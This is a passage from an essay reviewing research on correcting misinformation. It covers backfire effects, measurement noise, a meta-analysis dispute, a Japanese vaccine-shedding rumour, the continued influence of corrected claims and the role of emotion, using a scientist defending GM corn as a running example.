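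In another experiment that Ecker and colleagues describe, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky tried to make familiarity as strong as possible. Participants saw each false claim three times. Some were older adults, who tend to forget the details of a correction while still finding the claim familiar, and some waited up to three weeks before answering. In every condition, belief in the false claims was lower than before the correction, even when the correction contained little detail.

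The best remaining evidence for familiarity backfire came from Pluviano and colleagues. In 2017 they gave people a leaflet contrasting vaccine myths with facts. A week later, those readers believed more strongly than a comparison group that vaccines cause side effects and autism, and were less willing to vaccinate a child. They found a similar increase in false beliefs among parents in 2019. But the studies had only 120 and 60 participants, split across several groups.

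Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated the 2017 study with 380 people in Britain and reported the results in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*. They used the same ten pairs of myths and facts. One myth was that natural immunity is better than vaccine immunity, and the matching fact was that vaccines produce a similar response while protecting against the disease's severe complications. They also added a version that labelled the myths as myths but gave no facts, since this should be most likely to leave people with only a familiar claim.

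The researchers also improved the measurement by asking seven questions each on side effects, autism and willingness to vaccinate. The myths-and-facts leaflet reduced misconceptions. No version increased them, immediately or a week later, compared with people's earlier answers or with the answers of people who had read unrelated health advice. This is fairly strong evidence against the original result, because the researchers used the same materials with more people and better questions.

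A rebuttal should be most likely to spread a claim that people have never heard before, since they know the claim only from the rebuttal. In experiments on obscure claims with 1,718 participants in total, Ecker and colleagues (2020) found one small backfire on an indirect measure, which disappeared in a larger repeat. In the third experiment, they also put extra demands on people's attention while they read the fact-checks, to make the details harder to remember, and still concluded that the fact-checks were safe.

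Those fact-checks stated each claim and marked it "FALSE". A spokesperson usually says that something did not happen, and such a denial might work differently if nobody has suggested that it did. Autry and Duarte tested unprompted denials using stories that included sentences such as "the car was not blue". In one experiment, people who read the denial were more likely to rely on the false detail than people who had read nothing about it. The effect was not statistically significant in a second experiment with more stories.

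Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, suspected that readers had found the denials odd. If someone mentions out of nowhere that a car was not blue, a reader may wonder why. The researchers therefore wrote news reports in which a denial would sound natural. In one, a football club leaves its star player out of an important match, and the chairman says that this is not because he failed a drug test. Only some readers had already seen the drug rumour.

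The researchers then asked open questions such as "How could such a situation be avoided in the future?" A reader who suggested more drug testing would be relying on the false claim. The denials did not backfire among people new to the rumour, whether they answered immediately or a week later. In a third experiment, the researchers chose stories that would make readers doubt the denial. There was some sign of backfire in the open answers, but not when people rated statements on a scale.

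If a seed company with a poor reputation announces that its corn does not cause allergies, people who have never heard the rumour may start to wonder whether it does. The evidence for this effect is mixed and comes from one experiment, but it is plausible that people react this way more because they distrust the company than because the denial makes the claim familiar. An independent laboratory could make the same denial with less risk.

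### Volume

Researchers have tested the overkill argument much less. By 2020 only one study, by Ecker and others in 2019, had tested it directly. According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, that study provided no evidence that too many counterarguments cause backfire. A larger number of relevant counterarguments generally reduced misconceptions further, as the results from persuasive AI would suggest. The relevance of the counterarguments is important because a scientist who adds ten weak reasons to two good ones makes her case easier to attack.

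### How noise can look like backfire

Even when a correction lowers everybody's belief, noise in their answers may make many people appear to move the wrong way. Suppose a correction lowers each person's true belief in the allergy claim by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and noise gives the change between a person's two ratings a standard deviation of 2 points. The drop is then half a standard deviation of the noise.

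A person will seem to believe the claim more than before whenever the noise raises their answer by more than the one point that the correction took off. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of this is

*P*(noise > 1) = *P*(*Z* > 0.5) ≈ 0.31,

where *Z* is the noise measured in standard deviations. A researcher who counted these people could report that the correction backfired on 31% of them, although it worked on every one.

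The table shows what happens if the researcher also questions people who get no correction, ignores small rises, or asks four questions and averages the answers. Averaging halves the noise if the errors in the four answers are independent.

| What the researcher counts | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise, one question | 50% | 31% |
| A rise of at least 2 points, one question | 16% | 7% |
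| Any rise, average of four questions | 50% | 16% |

In each row, fewer people seem to move the wrong way after a correction than without one. The 31% after a correction is alarming only if it isn't compared with the 50% without one.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in real answers. They ran two experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans, on 21 false claims about topics from the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a British spread, contains meat. Everyone rated the claims twice, three weeks apart, and about half saw a correction after the first rating. The researchers counted only rises of at least 2 points out of 10.

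In the first experiment, belief in a claim rose by that much in an average of 12.65% of people who had read the correction and 24.03% of people who had not. The second experiment gave similar results. For some claims, about a third of the people who read the correction believed the claim more afterward, but no claim had a significantly higher rate of this with a correction than without one.

This comparison could make corrections look slightly more effective than they are, because rating a false claim once makes it more familiar, and the uncorrected group's average belief did rise a little. The researchers therefore also compared the corrected group's final ratings with the uncorrected group's first ratings, given before any repetition. Belief was still much lower in the corrected group.

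The researchers also tested why some claims seemed to backfire more than others. For each claim, they measured how closely the uncorrected participants' two ratings agreed (test–retest reliability). Differences in reliability accounted for 37% of the variation in backfire rates between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Low reliability can come from careless answers or from people having no settled opinion on a topic such as Marmite.

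Claims that people considered important or believed strongly did not backfire more than others, although the identity argument implies that they should. In the second experiment, belief was most likely to rise for the claims people had believed least at first. Noise would produce this pattern, since a low rating has more room to go up than down. New claims also seemed to backfire more often than familiar ones, but people's answers about new claims were less reliable. Once the researchers allowed for this, novelty explained no further variation in the first experiment and only about 7% in the second.

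Müller and Holzinger (2026), in *When Truth Misleads*, report much higher rates of backfire. They divided 45 Austrian students into three groups and asked them to rate three claims before and after an exercise. One group read a conventional fact-check, and a control group thought about the arguments for and against each claim. The third group compared how people with different outlooks would judge the claim, which Müller and Holzinger call "phase-aware" analysis. They counted any movement away from the truth as backfire, which occurred in 39.3% of answers in the fact-checking group, 25.9% in the control group and 13.6% in the phase-aware group.

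The control group had no fact-check that could backfire, so 25.9% of its answers moved the wrong way for other reasons. The remaining gap, between 22 of 56 answers in the other group and 15 of 58 in the control group, is small enough to be chance. Müller and Holzinger tested the three groups' average changes and found no significant difference.

A more serious problem is that they may have scored one of the claims backwards. In their results, they treat the claim about vaccines and DNA as true, but their supplement words it as "Vaccines alter the human genetic material" and correctly labels it false. If students rated that sentence, those who doubted it more after reading the fact-check were right, but the analysis counted them as backfires.

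The fact-checking group's average change on this claim was −1.42 points, its worst result. Reversing the score for all three groups changes the outcome of the whole study:

| Group | Average change towards the truth, as reported | With the vaccine claim reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check | −0.39 | +0.57 |
| Phase-aware analysis | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| Control | −0.14 | 0.00 |

Müller and Holzinger report that fact-checks did the most harm to students who trusted institutions, the opposite of what their theory predicted. If the vaccine score is backwards, some of this apparent harm may be trusting students accepting a correct fact-check, which would help explain the unexpected result.

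The second claim, that urban trees significantly reduce air pollution, has a milder version of the same problem. The fact-check explained that the effect is limited and depends on the street. A student who then lowered their rating had understood it, but because the claim was scored as true, the lower rating counted as backfire. The only claim classed as false in both the results and the supplement is that 5G mobile networks seriously damage health. The fact-check of that claim moved students a full point towards the truth, further than either of the other exercises did. The study is therefore very weak evidence that fact-checking backfires.

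### A dispute over an average

In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) of attempts to correct misinformation about science. They concluded that these attempts "were, on average, not successful", which seemed to contradict most of the experiments above. After they fixed some errors in their data, the overall effect across 75 studies and 245 separate results was 0.11 standard deviations, not statistically different from zero.

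Chan and Albarracin (2025), replying to their critics, explain that their "debunking effect" averages two comparisons. The "correction effect" is the difference between people who received only the misinformation and people who also received a correction, or between the same people's answers before and after the correction. The "misinformation persistence effect" compares people who received both with people who received neither, or the same people's final answers with their answers before the misinformation. Chan and Albarracin reversed the sign of the persistence results before averaging them with the correction results.

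The earlier example, in which average belief was 3 without the claim, 6 with it and 4.5 after a rebuttal, shows what this does.

| Estimate | What it compares | In the example | In the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction effect | Claim only, and claim plus rebuttal | 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Persistence effect, with a minus sign | Neither, and claim plus rebuttal | 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 | −0.39 |
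| Debunking effect | The average of all results of both kinds | 0 | 0.11 |

The rebuttal undid half of the damage, but averaging that half with the half that remained gives a debunking effect of zero. In *Meaningless Means #4*, on the blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) compares this to a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect.

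The −0.39 in the table is Simmons's estimate. His estimate of the correction effect was 0.48, compared with Chan and Albarracin's 0.39, because he used a different statistical model. The overall figure was slightly above zero largely because the data included more correction results than persistence results. With equal numbers of each, it would have been even closer to zero.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing to reduce false beliefs about science. Chan and Albarracin reviewed the same 52 papers and counted only six that did so, or about 12%.

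Chan and Albarracin reply that they never said corrections had no effect. They mainly wanted to know what makes debunking more or less successful. Only 28% of the experiments reported both kinds of result, so including both gave them more data. They also argue that "debunking" a claim means getting rid of it, not just weakening it. That standard is reasonable, but persistence alone measures it, and averaging persistence with another measure makes the result harder to interpret.

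Their other reason concerns publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish only the results they hoped for. Weak corrections seemed to be missing from the correction results, and cases where little misinformation persisted seemed to be missing from the persistence results. The combined results looked more balanced, but two opposite biases can offset each other while both remain. The true correction effect may therefore be smaller than 0.39.

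The debunking effect is also a poor test for backfire. In the example, a rebuttal that lowered belief only from 6 to 5 would have a correction effect of 1 and a persistence effect of −2, which average −0.5. Chan and Albarracin say that a negative value would signal backfire, but this rebuttal helped everyone who read it.

In *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, Hu, Lu and Yang reran the original analysis and got the same main results. This confirms the calculations but doesn't establish whether the average is meaningful.

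Taken at face value, a correction effect of 0.39 means that the average person who read a correction believed the claim less strongly than did about 65% of the people who read none. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages, including his own, because the studies differ so much. Still, the pessimists have a point about the size of the effect. Chan and Albarracin note that their earlier meta-analysis, which was not limited to science, found correction effects of 1.14 to 1.33, around three times as large.

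In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful*, Chan recommends giving detailed corrections, familiarizing the audience with the subject, and keeping science out of party politics. Nyhan thinks it is most important to stop politicians and the media from tying false claims to people's group identities. This is a reason for the plant scientist to avoid describing opponents of GM corn as a political type.

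### Do denials spread rumours?

A rebuttal could lower belief among everyone who reads it and still help a rumour to spread. Laboratory experiments provide only part of the evidence we need. They suggest that people who first meet a claim in its rebuttal usually don't believe it more than people who have never heard it. If so, the earlier threshold of about 12% no longer applies, and a rebuttal lowers average belief however few people have already read the claim.

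But in an experiment, researchers decide who sees what, so they can't learn how many people would hear of a rumour only because of a denial, how many of those would search for it, or whether journalists would then spend a week covering it. They also can't see whether someone tells a neighbour that there was "something on the news about allergies" and leaves out the denial.

Data from social media can fill some of these gaps. In *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire*, Seki, Murata and colleagues (2026) studied a rumour on Japanese-language X in 2024. According to the rumour, people vaccinated against COVID-19 "shed" harmful substances that make unvaccinated people nearby ill. There is no scientific support for this. On 1 October, Japan began a routine vaccination programme that included a new type of vaccine, and posts about shedding more than tripled within a week. On 21 October, the broadcaster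 NHK and other major outlets reported that three medical societies had denied the rumour.

The researchers collected 109,170 posts containing the Japanese word for "shedding", along with 478,089 reposts. They grouped the posts by which users had reposted them, and almost all fell into two clusters, one promoting the rumour and one denying it. They then counted how many users reposted each kind in each 20-day period.

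| Period in 2024 | Users reposting the rumour | Users reposting denials |
|---|---|---|
| 11–30 September | 14,157 | 4,810 |
| 1–20 October (vaccinations begin) | 19,081 | 20,765 |
| 21 October–9 November (news reports deny the rumour) | 6,642 | 16,630 |
| 10–29 November | 3,566 | 2,667 |
| 30 November–19 December | 4,803 | 2,265 |

The number of users reposting the rumour fell by about two thirds after 21 October, while the number reposting denials fell by only a fifth. If the news reports had provoked the rumour's supporters or brought it many new ones, more users should have reposted it after that date.

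We can't say how much of this the denial caused. Interest was already fading after the start of the vaccination programme, and the researchers had no similar rumour without a denial for comparison. Among users who reposted one side, the share who reposted the rumour had already dropped from 75% to 48% before the news reports. It dropped further to 28% afterwards, then rose to 62% over the last two periods, when few people on either side were still posting.

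Posts about shedding also rose, from 3,634 in the week before the reports to 4,226 in the week after. Posts denying the rumour briefly outnumbered posts promoting it, so much of the new attention came from people who rejected it. But their followers heard about shedding too, and nobody knows how many were hearing about it for the first time or what they made of it.

Of the 43,034 users active before or after the October surge, only 77 went from reposting the rumour to reposting denials. About 15,000 who had reposted the rumour stopped reposting either side, while nearly 14,000 who had been silent began to repost denials. Those who stopped may still believe the rumour, and people who switched to another word for shedding would have dropped out of the data. Even so, having fewer people spread a rumour is a benefit. The researchers thank Meiji Seika Pharma, which sells the new vaccine in Japan,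 for its cooperation, and state that it had no role in the analysis.

A more common problem may be that rebuttals reach too few of the people who saw the claim. Nyhan cites research on Americans' browsing in the weeks before the 2016 presidential election. Of the people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website, only 3% also read the fact-check. We can't judge the publicity argument from this figure, because we would also need to know how many of the fact-check's readers were new to the claim. But it does suggest that fact-checkers should worry at least as much about failing to reach the claim's audience as about enlarging it.

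### The handbook's new advice

Cook and Lewandowsky did much to popularise the warnings about backfire, and both later helped to withdraw them. In the 2020 edition of their handbook, Lewandowsky and colleagues tell debunkers not to avoid correcting misinformation for fear of strengthening it. They say repeating a myth while refuting it is safe in many circumstances and can make the correction more effective. They no longer warn against giving too many relevant arguments, and they call the concern about worldview backfire disproportionate.

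They accept that backfire can happen, and mention a study in which it occurred among Republicans who read about measures to limit climate change. They admit that researchers still don't know why some people sometimes react this way. They also advise against stigmatising a group for its false beliefs, because this is likely to drive people further apart.

This and the later experiments leave a few situations in which a speaker should be careful. A rebuttal is riskiest when the audience distrusts the speaker, or when it denies something nobody present has heard and gives no reason for bringing it up. It may also harden attitudes or intentions even as it lowers belief in the claim, as happened with the parents who were already wary of vaccines. At the public meeting, the parent has already raised the allergy claim in front of everyone, so the scientist has little reason to fear that answering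 it will make people believe it more.

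## Why corrected claims keep their influence, and what emotion adds

If the scientist explains the allergy tests well, the parent may believe her and still leave GM corn on the shelf. She has corrected one belief, but other beliefs, feelings and habits also affect what people decide to eat or inject.

### Parents who accepted a correction

The wary parents Harford describes took part in a trial of messages about the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) asked 1,759 American parents about their attitudes to vaccines. About twelve days later, they randomly assigned each parent one of four messages or a text about feeding birds.

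Three of the messages used the CDC's wording almost unchanged. One gave the evidence that the vaccine does not cause autism, one described the dangers of the three diseases, and one was a mother's account of how her baby son nearly died of measles. The fourth was a set of photographs of children with the diseases. The table gives estimates for the one-third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines. A dash means no statistically significant difference from the parents who read about birds.

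| Message | Strongly agree that some vaccines cause autism | Think serious side effects from MMR very likely | Very likely to give MMR to a future child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding birds | 8.9% | 7.7% | 70% |
| Evidence against the autism link | 5.1% | – | 45% |
| Dangers of the diseases | – | – | – |
| Mother's story | – | 13.8% | – |
| Photographs of sick children | 12.6% | – | – |

None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate. The correction reduced belief in the autism link, but among parents wary of vaccines it also cut the share who were very likely to vaccinate a future child from 70% to 45%. It had no significant effect on the intentions of parents with better attitudes to vaccines. The wary parents believed the autism claim less after the correction, so this was not, strictly speaking, a backfire effect.

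The correction did not significantly reduce concern about side effects in general, which would fit Reifler's explanation that these parents thought of other reasons for their reluctance. Under the weighted sum of beliefs, a parent could believe the claim less and still become less willing to vaccinate. For example, reading about vaccine safety might make a parent think more about side effects other than autism.

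| Belief about the vaccine | *b* × *e* before | Attention before | *b* × *e* after | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It causes autism | −1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| It protects against measles | +4.5 | 0.5 | +4.5 | 0.3 |
| It has other serious side effects | −2 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.5 |

Before the correction, the parent's attitude is 1.40. If the correction changed only the belief about autism, the attitude would improve to 1.70. But the correction also shifts the parent's attention, and the attitude falls to 0.25.

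The fall in intentions is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. The least favourable group contained 678 parents split five ways, so only about 136 saw each message. Nyhan and colleagues asked about a hypothetical future child and did not check whether any parents went on to vaccinate. The messages also didn't name their source. Parents trust their child's doctor most on vaccine safety, so the same correction might have worked differently coming from a doctor.

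The mother's story and the photographs also backfired. Nyhan and colleagues think that seeing a child in danger made parents more alert to danger in general, including danger from the vaccine, but *Correcting vaccine misinformation* failed to reproduce a backfire driven by fear.

### A trial of COVID-19 corrections

*Different vaccination debunking interventions*, by Morgan, Kornides and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in which corrections did not backfire. The researchers randomly assigned 892 American adults with concerns about vaccine safety to receive one of three kinds of correction or no message. The corrections addressed myths such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility. One kind stated the myth and then the facts, one put the myth between two facts, and one gave only the facts.

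CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests* reports that no version weakened people's intentions. The version that began with the myth strengthened the intention to get a booster among people who had already had the first two doses, but no version made a difference among people who had not. The university's press release, Penn Medicine's *What are the best ways to debunk COVID vaccine misinformation?* (2025), opens by saying that hesitant people became more likely to consider the vaccine, which describes that result too broadly.

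The trial doesn't show that the earlier result on parents was a fluke. Of the 531 people who had received at most one dose, 65% had no intention of getting one in the next year, so a correction could hardly have made them less willing. The wary parents' intentions started much higher, so they had more room to drop. The people deciding about a booster are a better test, because 84% of them had at least a weak intention to get one. No version reduced that intention.

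Lee and Albarracín offer a reason why correcting a belief often doesn't change people's intentions. They argue that a belief affects behaviour only if people connect it with a decision they are making. Once they have decided, they can keep the intention but forget the belief that led to it. Someone who gave up GM food ten years ago because of an allergy scare may still avoid it without remembering why, in which case correcting the scare would come too late to change what they buy.

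They therefore recommend correcting a claim early, before people settle into an attitude or a habit. They also suggest telling people what to do as well as what to believe, at the time and place where people make the decision. A correction about masks might work better at the entrance to a public building than on television in the middle of the night. Bypassing is another option, since it targets the attitude directly.

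### The warehouse fire

The continued influence effect is people's tendency to go on reasoning from a claim they know is false. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 University of Michigan students a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire, adapted from a 1988 experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow.

Some students read in the fifth message that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Half of them read in the next message that this was wrong and the closet had been empty, while the other half did not read the correction until the twelfth message. A comparison group never read about paint or gas. Afterwards, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay.

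Both groups that had read the correction mentioned the paint and gas more often than the comparison group did. More surprisingly, the timing of the correction made no difference. Students who read it at once had little time to draw conclusions from the claim, so they apparently went back to the paint and gas later, when they needed a cause to answer a question and the story contained no other. This counts against an explanation Johnson and Seifert had considered, that people draw conclusions before the correction arrives and then can't find and remove them all.

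That is the reasoning behind the advice to replace a false explanation with a true one. In a 1994 version of the experiment, Johnson and Seifert told some readers that the fire was probably arson. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated it online with 78 Americans. Readers who got a correction mentioned the paint and gas less often than readers who got none, whether or not they also learned about the arson. Their experiment was too small to tell whether the arson explanation reduced these mentions further.

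Psychologists disagree about why corrected claims keep their influence. People might remember the claim but fail to recall the correction when they answer a question, or they might never have fully revised their picture of what happened. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Its 435 participants read a news report about dead fish near a waterworks, which said that a company had dumped toxic chemicals in the water, and then read a retraction. The claim and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger.

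When participants knew the source of a statement before reading it, they gave more weight to the journalist. When they learned the source only afterward, its credibility made no difference, even though they still learned it well before they had to judge what had happened. So people seem to decide how much weight to give a correction while they are taking it in. The scientist should probably tell the meeting who she is and who pays her before she describes the allergy tests.

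### Conclusions that outlive the claim

People also draw other conclusions from a false claim, and a correction may not change them. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) gave 263 Americans a news article about a fictional fraud, and then gave half of them a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it changed what readers had concluded about the subject's character and likely behaviour. The researchers found the same pattern among 429 Dutch adults, using several kinds of correction.

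Part of the explanation is logical. A parent who hears that a company's corn made people ill may conclude that the company is careless and that nobody checks its products. The allergy tests show that the corn did not make those people ill, but they do not disprove either conclusion. To change those conclusions, the scientist has to give evidence about how the company and its regulators behave.

Accusations against people can also keep their influence after being corrected. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, showed about 950 Americans mock social media posts about invented politicians. Candidates who were accused of misconduct in one post and cleared in another got lower ratings than candidates who were never accused. The effect roughly halved within half an hour, but in the second experiment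 it was still there two days later.

The lower ratings persisted even when the researchers counted only cases where participants correctly remembered which posts they had seen, so forgetting does not explain this well. The effect on first ratings was larger among people who said they trusted their intuitive feelings, but political orientation made no difference.

Other experiments on people's reputations have had less consistent results. In *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), Cohen and colleagues report mixed evidence from three experiments in which participants read a list of statements about a man called John. One statement was false and damaging, for instance that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. They also cite earlier work in which a retraction completely undid the harm.

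Once corrected, false praise seems to affect opinion differently from false blame. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID-19*, by van Huijstee and others, describes two experiments, with 403 and 437 people, in which participants read a false news report that a hospital had either a high death rate or a high recovery rate from COVID-19. After a correction, those who had read the bad news still thought somewhat worse of the hospital. But those who had read the good news also ended up thinking worse of it than they had at the start.

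If this holds for technologies as well, critics of a technology risk less by exaggerating than the companies that sell it. A false claim that GM corn causes allergies would still do the corn's reputation some damage after being corrected, whereas a seed company caught exaggerating its yields would be worse off than if it had said nothing.

Van Huijstee and colleagues also compared corrections with warnings given in advance. Corrections after the false claim reduced its effect on attitudes and intentions, but warnings did not significantly reduce it, which is a reason not to rely on prebunking alone. In her doctoral thesis, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter* (2026), van Huijstee reports that even corrections explaining why a claim was wrong reduced belief more than they improved negative attitudes.

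### How long a correction lasts

Van Huijstee describes the result as a "lasting stain" in VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation leaves lasting impression even after correction* (2026), but it is unclear how long the effect lasts. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) followed nearly 7,000 people in two experiments and found no lasting "belief echoes", meaning attitudes that stay damaged after a correction has changed the belief. Fact-checks changed people's beliefs immediately, but most of that change had disappeared within two weeks.

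Both sets of results could be right if the effect is real but fades. Cohen and colleagues found it after two days, well short of two weeks. Accusations about character may also have a longer-lasting effect than the claims Chae and colleagues used. An experiment that tracked readers' conclusions about a person or company for a month or more would help settle this.

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues sent some participants short reminders to think about accuracy, and the corrections lasted significantly longer. According to a summary by Song's research group, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), the fact-check stops coming to mind, though people haven't necessarily forgotten it.

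Opponents also keep talking after a correction. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) describes a four-wave experiment on climate change in which 2,898 Americans took part in the final wave. The benefits of accurate science coverage shrank with time and when people read sceptical opinion pieces. A scientist who answers the allergy claim once, in March, should not expect much of the effect to last until a vote in June. She could send the organisers a short summary to circulate before the vote.

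### Dread and the vivid case

Emotion might make these problems worse, since frightened people may care less about the facts in a rebuttal. The psychologist Paul Slovic spent decades studying why people fear some technologies more than their death tolls seem to justify. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he described a study in which members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

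The experts' judgements of risk followed estimates of annual deaths fairly closely, but other people also considered the kind of risk. They were more afraid of risks that they could not control, that might kill many people at once, or that fell on people who got none of the benefits. Slovic called this cluster of qualities "dread". People also worried more about risks that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects, and many critics of GM food think it has these qualities.

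A figure for average harm addresses only part of this. Suppose the scientist tells the meeting that GM corn has caused no confirmed deaths. Someone who dreads a disaster that hasn't happened yet can accept the figure without feeling any safer, and so can someone who objects to having no choice. Slovic thought the public's idea of risk included legitimate considerations that experts tended to leave out.

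Slovic and his colleagues later argued that people often judge a risk by how they feel about the whole thing, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. People who like a technology tend to think it has large benefits and small risks, and people who dislike it tend to think the reverse. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others told people about either a technology's benefits or its risks, but not both. Those who learned that the benefits were large tended to judge the risks to be lower, though they had read nothing new about the risks.

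If the parent judges GM corn this way, the dislike may have come before the belief about allergies. In that case, if the scientist refuted the belief, the parent would soon find another reason to dislike the corn.

One person's story can also move people more than statistics about many people. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave about twice as much to a charity after reading about one hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced donations.

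An average may also fail to answer a vivid case for a second reason, unrelated to emotion. Suppose 100 million people eat corn in a given week and one in 100,000 of them gets hives that week for some unrelated reason. Then 1,000 people can truthfully say that they ate corn and fell ill. The scientist can correctly show that people who eat GM corn are no more likely to get hives than anyone else, but each of those 1,000 people will still want to know what caused their hives. If the parent at the meeting is one of them, citing the average will sound like a refusal to answer.

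She should therefore discuss the individual case as well as the average, even if she can only say she doesn't know what caused this reaction. The same applies to promoters' stories. A farmer whose GM crop did very well last year may be telling the truth, and the National Academies' figures on average yields don't explain that farmer's harvest either.

### Does emotion hide bad arguments?

People might also overlook a flaw in an argument because the argument stirs their emotions. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short arguments with known fallacies and had AI models write 800 versions that were more emotional. One of the arguments was, in effect, that being overweight shortens life because it is unhealthy, which is circular. A model made it more emotional by adding words such as "heartbreakingly" and "tragically". For each argument,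 three people named the fallacy, rated how convincing the argument was and chose the emotion they felt most strongly.

The judges were worse at identifying fallacies in the emotional versions. Their score fell from 0.56 to about 0.48, where 1 is perfect. But they found these versions barely more convincing, by 0.04 standard deviations. Most of the arguments convinced hardly anyone, and the average rating was 1.67 out of 5.

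Judges performed worst when they felt fear or sadness, scoring 0.28 and 0.34 respectively, compared with 0.44 when they felt no emotion and 0.53 when they felt enjoyment. Chen and colleagues did not assign these feelings, so perhaps the arguments that frightened people were also harder to analyse. The AI models may also have accidentally changed the logic of some arguments, since they preserved the original fallacy only 89% of the time in a preliminary check.

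In a larger experiment, persuasion techniques reduced overall agreement with statements about climate change, mainly because people agreed less with the true ones. Nohlen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, showed true and false statements to 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. They added techniques such as loaded language, name-calling and thought-terminating clichés, which are stock phrases that shut down discussion.

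Name-calling and thought-terminating clichés reduced agreement with both true and false statements. The two techniques that favoured false claims over true ones were appeals to authority and presenting the issue as a choice between two extremes. Neither is especially emotional. The techniques affected people with extreme views about climate change more than other people, which the researchers had not expected.

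These results suggest that the allergy claim persuades people mainly through the picture of a sick child, rather than the adjectives around it. They also give the scientist a reason to speak plainly, because calling the parent's claim hysterical may make her less persuasive, even though what she says about the corn is true.

### Stories as corrections

If a story makes a false claim persuasive, perhaps a correction should be a story too. People often follow and remember stories easily, and a story about a particular patient could replace the false account of what happened. Sangalang, Ophir and Cappella (2019) reported some success using stories to correct false beliefs about organic tobacco. A harder test is whether a story works better than the same information presented without one.

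In *You don't have to tell a story!* (2020), Ecker, Butler and Hamby compared corrections written as stories with corrections in plain text, keeping the information as similar as they could. Across three experiments, the stories corrected misinformation no better than the plain versions. This agrees with the experiments on AI persuasion, in which models that relied on facts were more persuasive than models that told stories.

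So the scientist does not need a touching story about a farmer. A story may still help if it contains information she would otherwise leave out, such as how doctors traced one person's reaction to shellfish. It may also get a bored audience to listen, though experiments with paid readers are poorly suited to measuring this. But listeners can take the wrong lesson from a frightening story, as the mother's account of her son's measles suggests.

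### Answering the fear as well as the claim

Emotional claims mostly call for a fuller reply rather than a different kind of reply. Jamieson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Using a mental model approach to undercut the effects of exposure*, studied the fear that DNA left over from manufacturing mRNA vaccines could enter a recipient's own DNA and cause cancer. In two randomised trials, they addressed this fear directly and in detail, with explanations based on how people picture such a process, and weakened the effects of the misconception.

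More detail can create new worries, though. SciComm Bites' *Myth-busting misfire* describes a study in which a correction about mRNA vaccines led readers with low acceptance of vaccines to think that live-virus vaccines posed a greater risk to society. They may have reasoned that if one vaccine needs defending on this point, the others must be worse. The scientist would invite the same inference if she assured the meeting that this corn is nothing like StarLink.

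When a false claim plays down a danger, a correction works partly by making people feel fear, anger or hope, according to a review summarised by The Communication Initiative. A speaker should therefore not always try to calm people down. If a company wrongly says that its new crop cannot harm any insects except pests, a correction that leaves beekeepers a little alarmed has succeeded.

The exception is a fear that does not depend on the claim. A parent who mainly fears having no say over what goes into food will get little from even a thorough explanation of the allergy tests. The scientist would do better to talk about labelling and who approves new crops. She can find out which fear it is by asking whether the parent would eat the corn if the tests were convincing. If the parent says no, she should ask what else worries them before using her two minutes on allergies.

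## Which framings shift opinion on new technology, and do they survive a reply?

After the scientist's two minutes, an opponent of GM corn will probably get two minutes too. In most framing experiments, participants read one message and then answer questions, so researchers learn only how well a frame works when nobody disputes it.

### When both sides get a turn

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied what happens when someone disputes a framing. Their experiments concerned a plan to limit a city's growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first asked other people to rate possible arguments, to tell strong frames from weak ones. For the city plan, preserving open space was a strong argument in favour, and the cost to the economy was a strong argument against. A weak argument against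 the plan was that ordinary voters did not know enough to decide such things.

Participants then read different combinations of these frames. A strong frame changed opinions when people read it alone, but strong frames from both sides roughly cancelled out, leaving opinions close to those of people who had read neither. Strong frames influenced opinion more than weak ones, and repeating a weak frame did little to make it more persuasive. Sometimes a weak frame pushed people towards the other side, perhaps because the strong argument looked better beside it.

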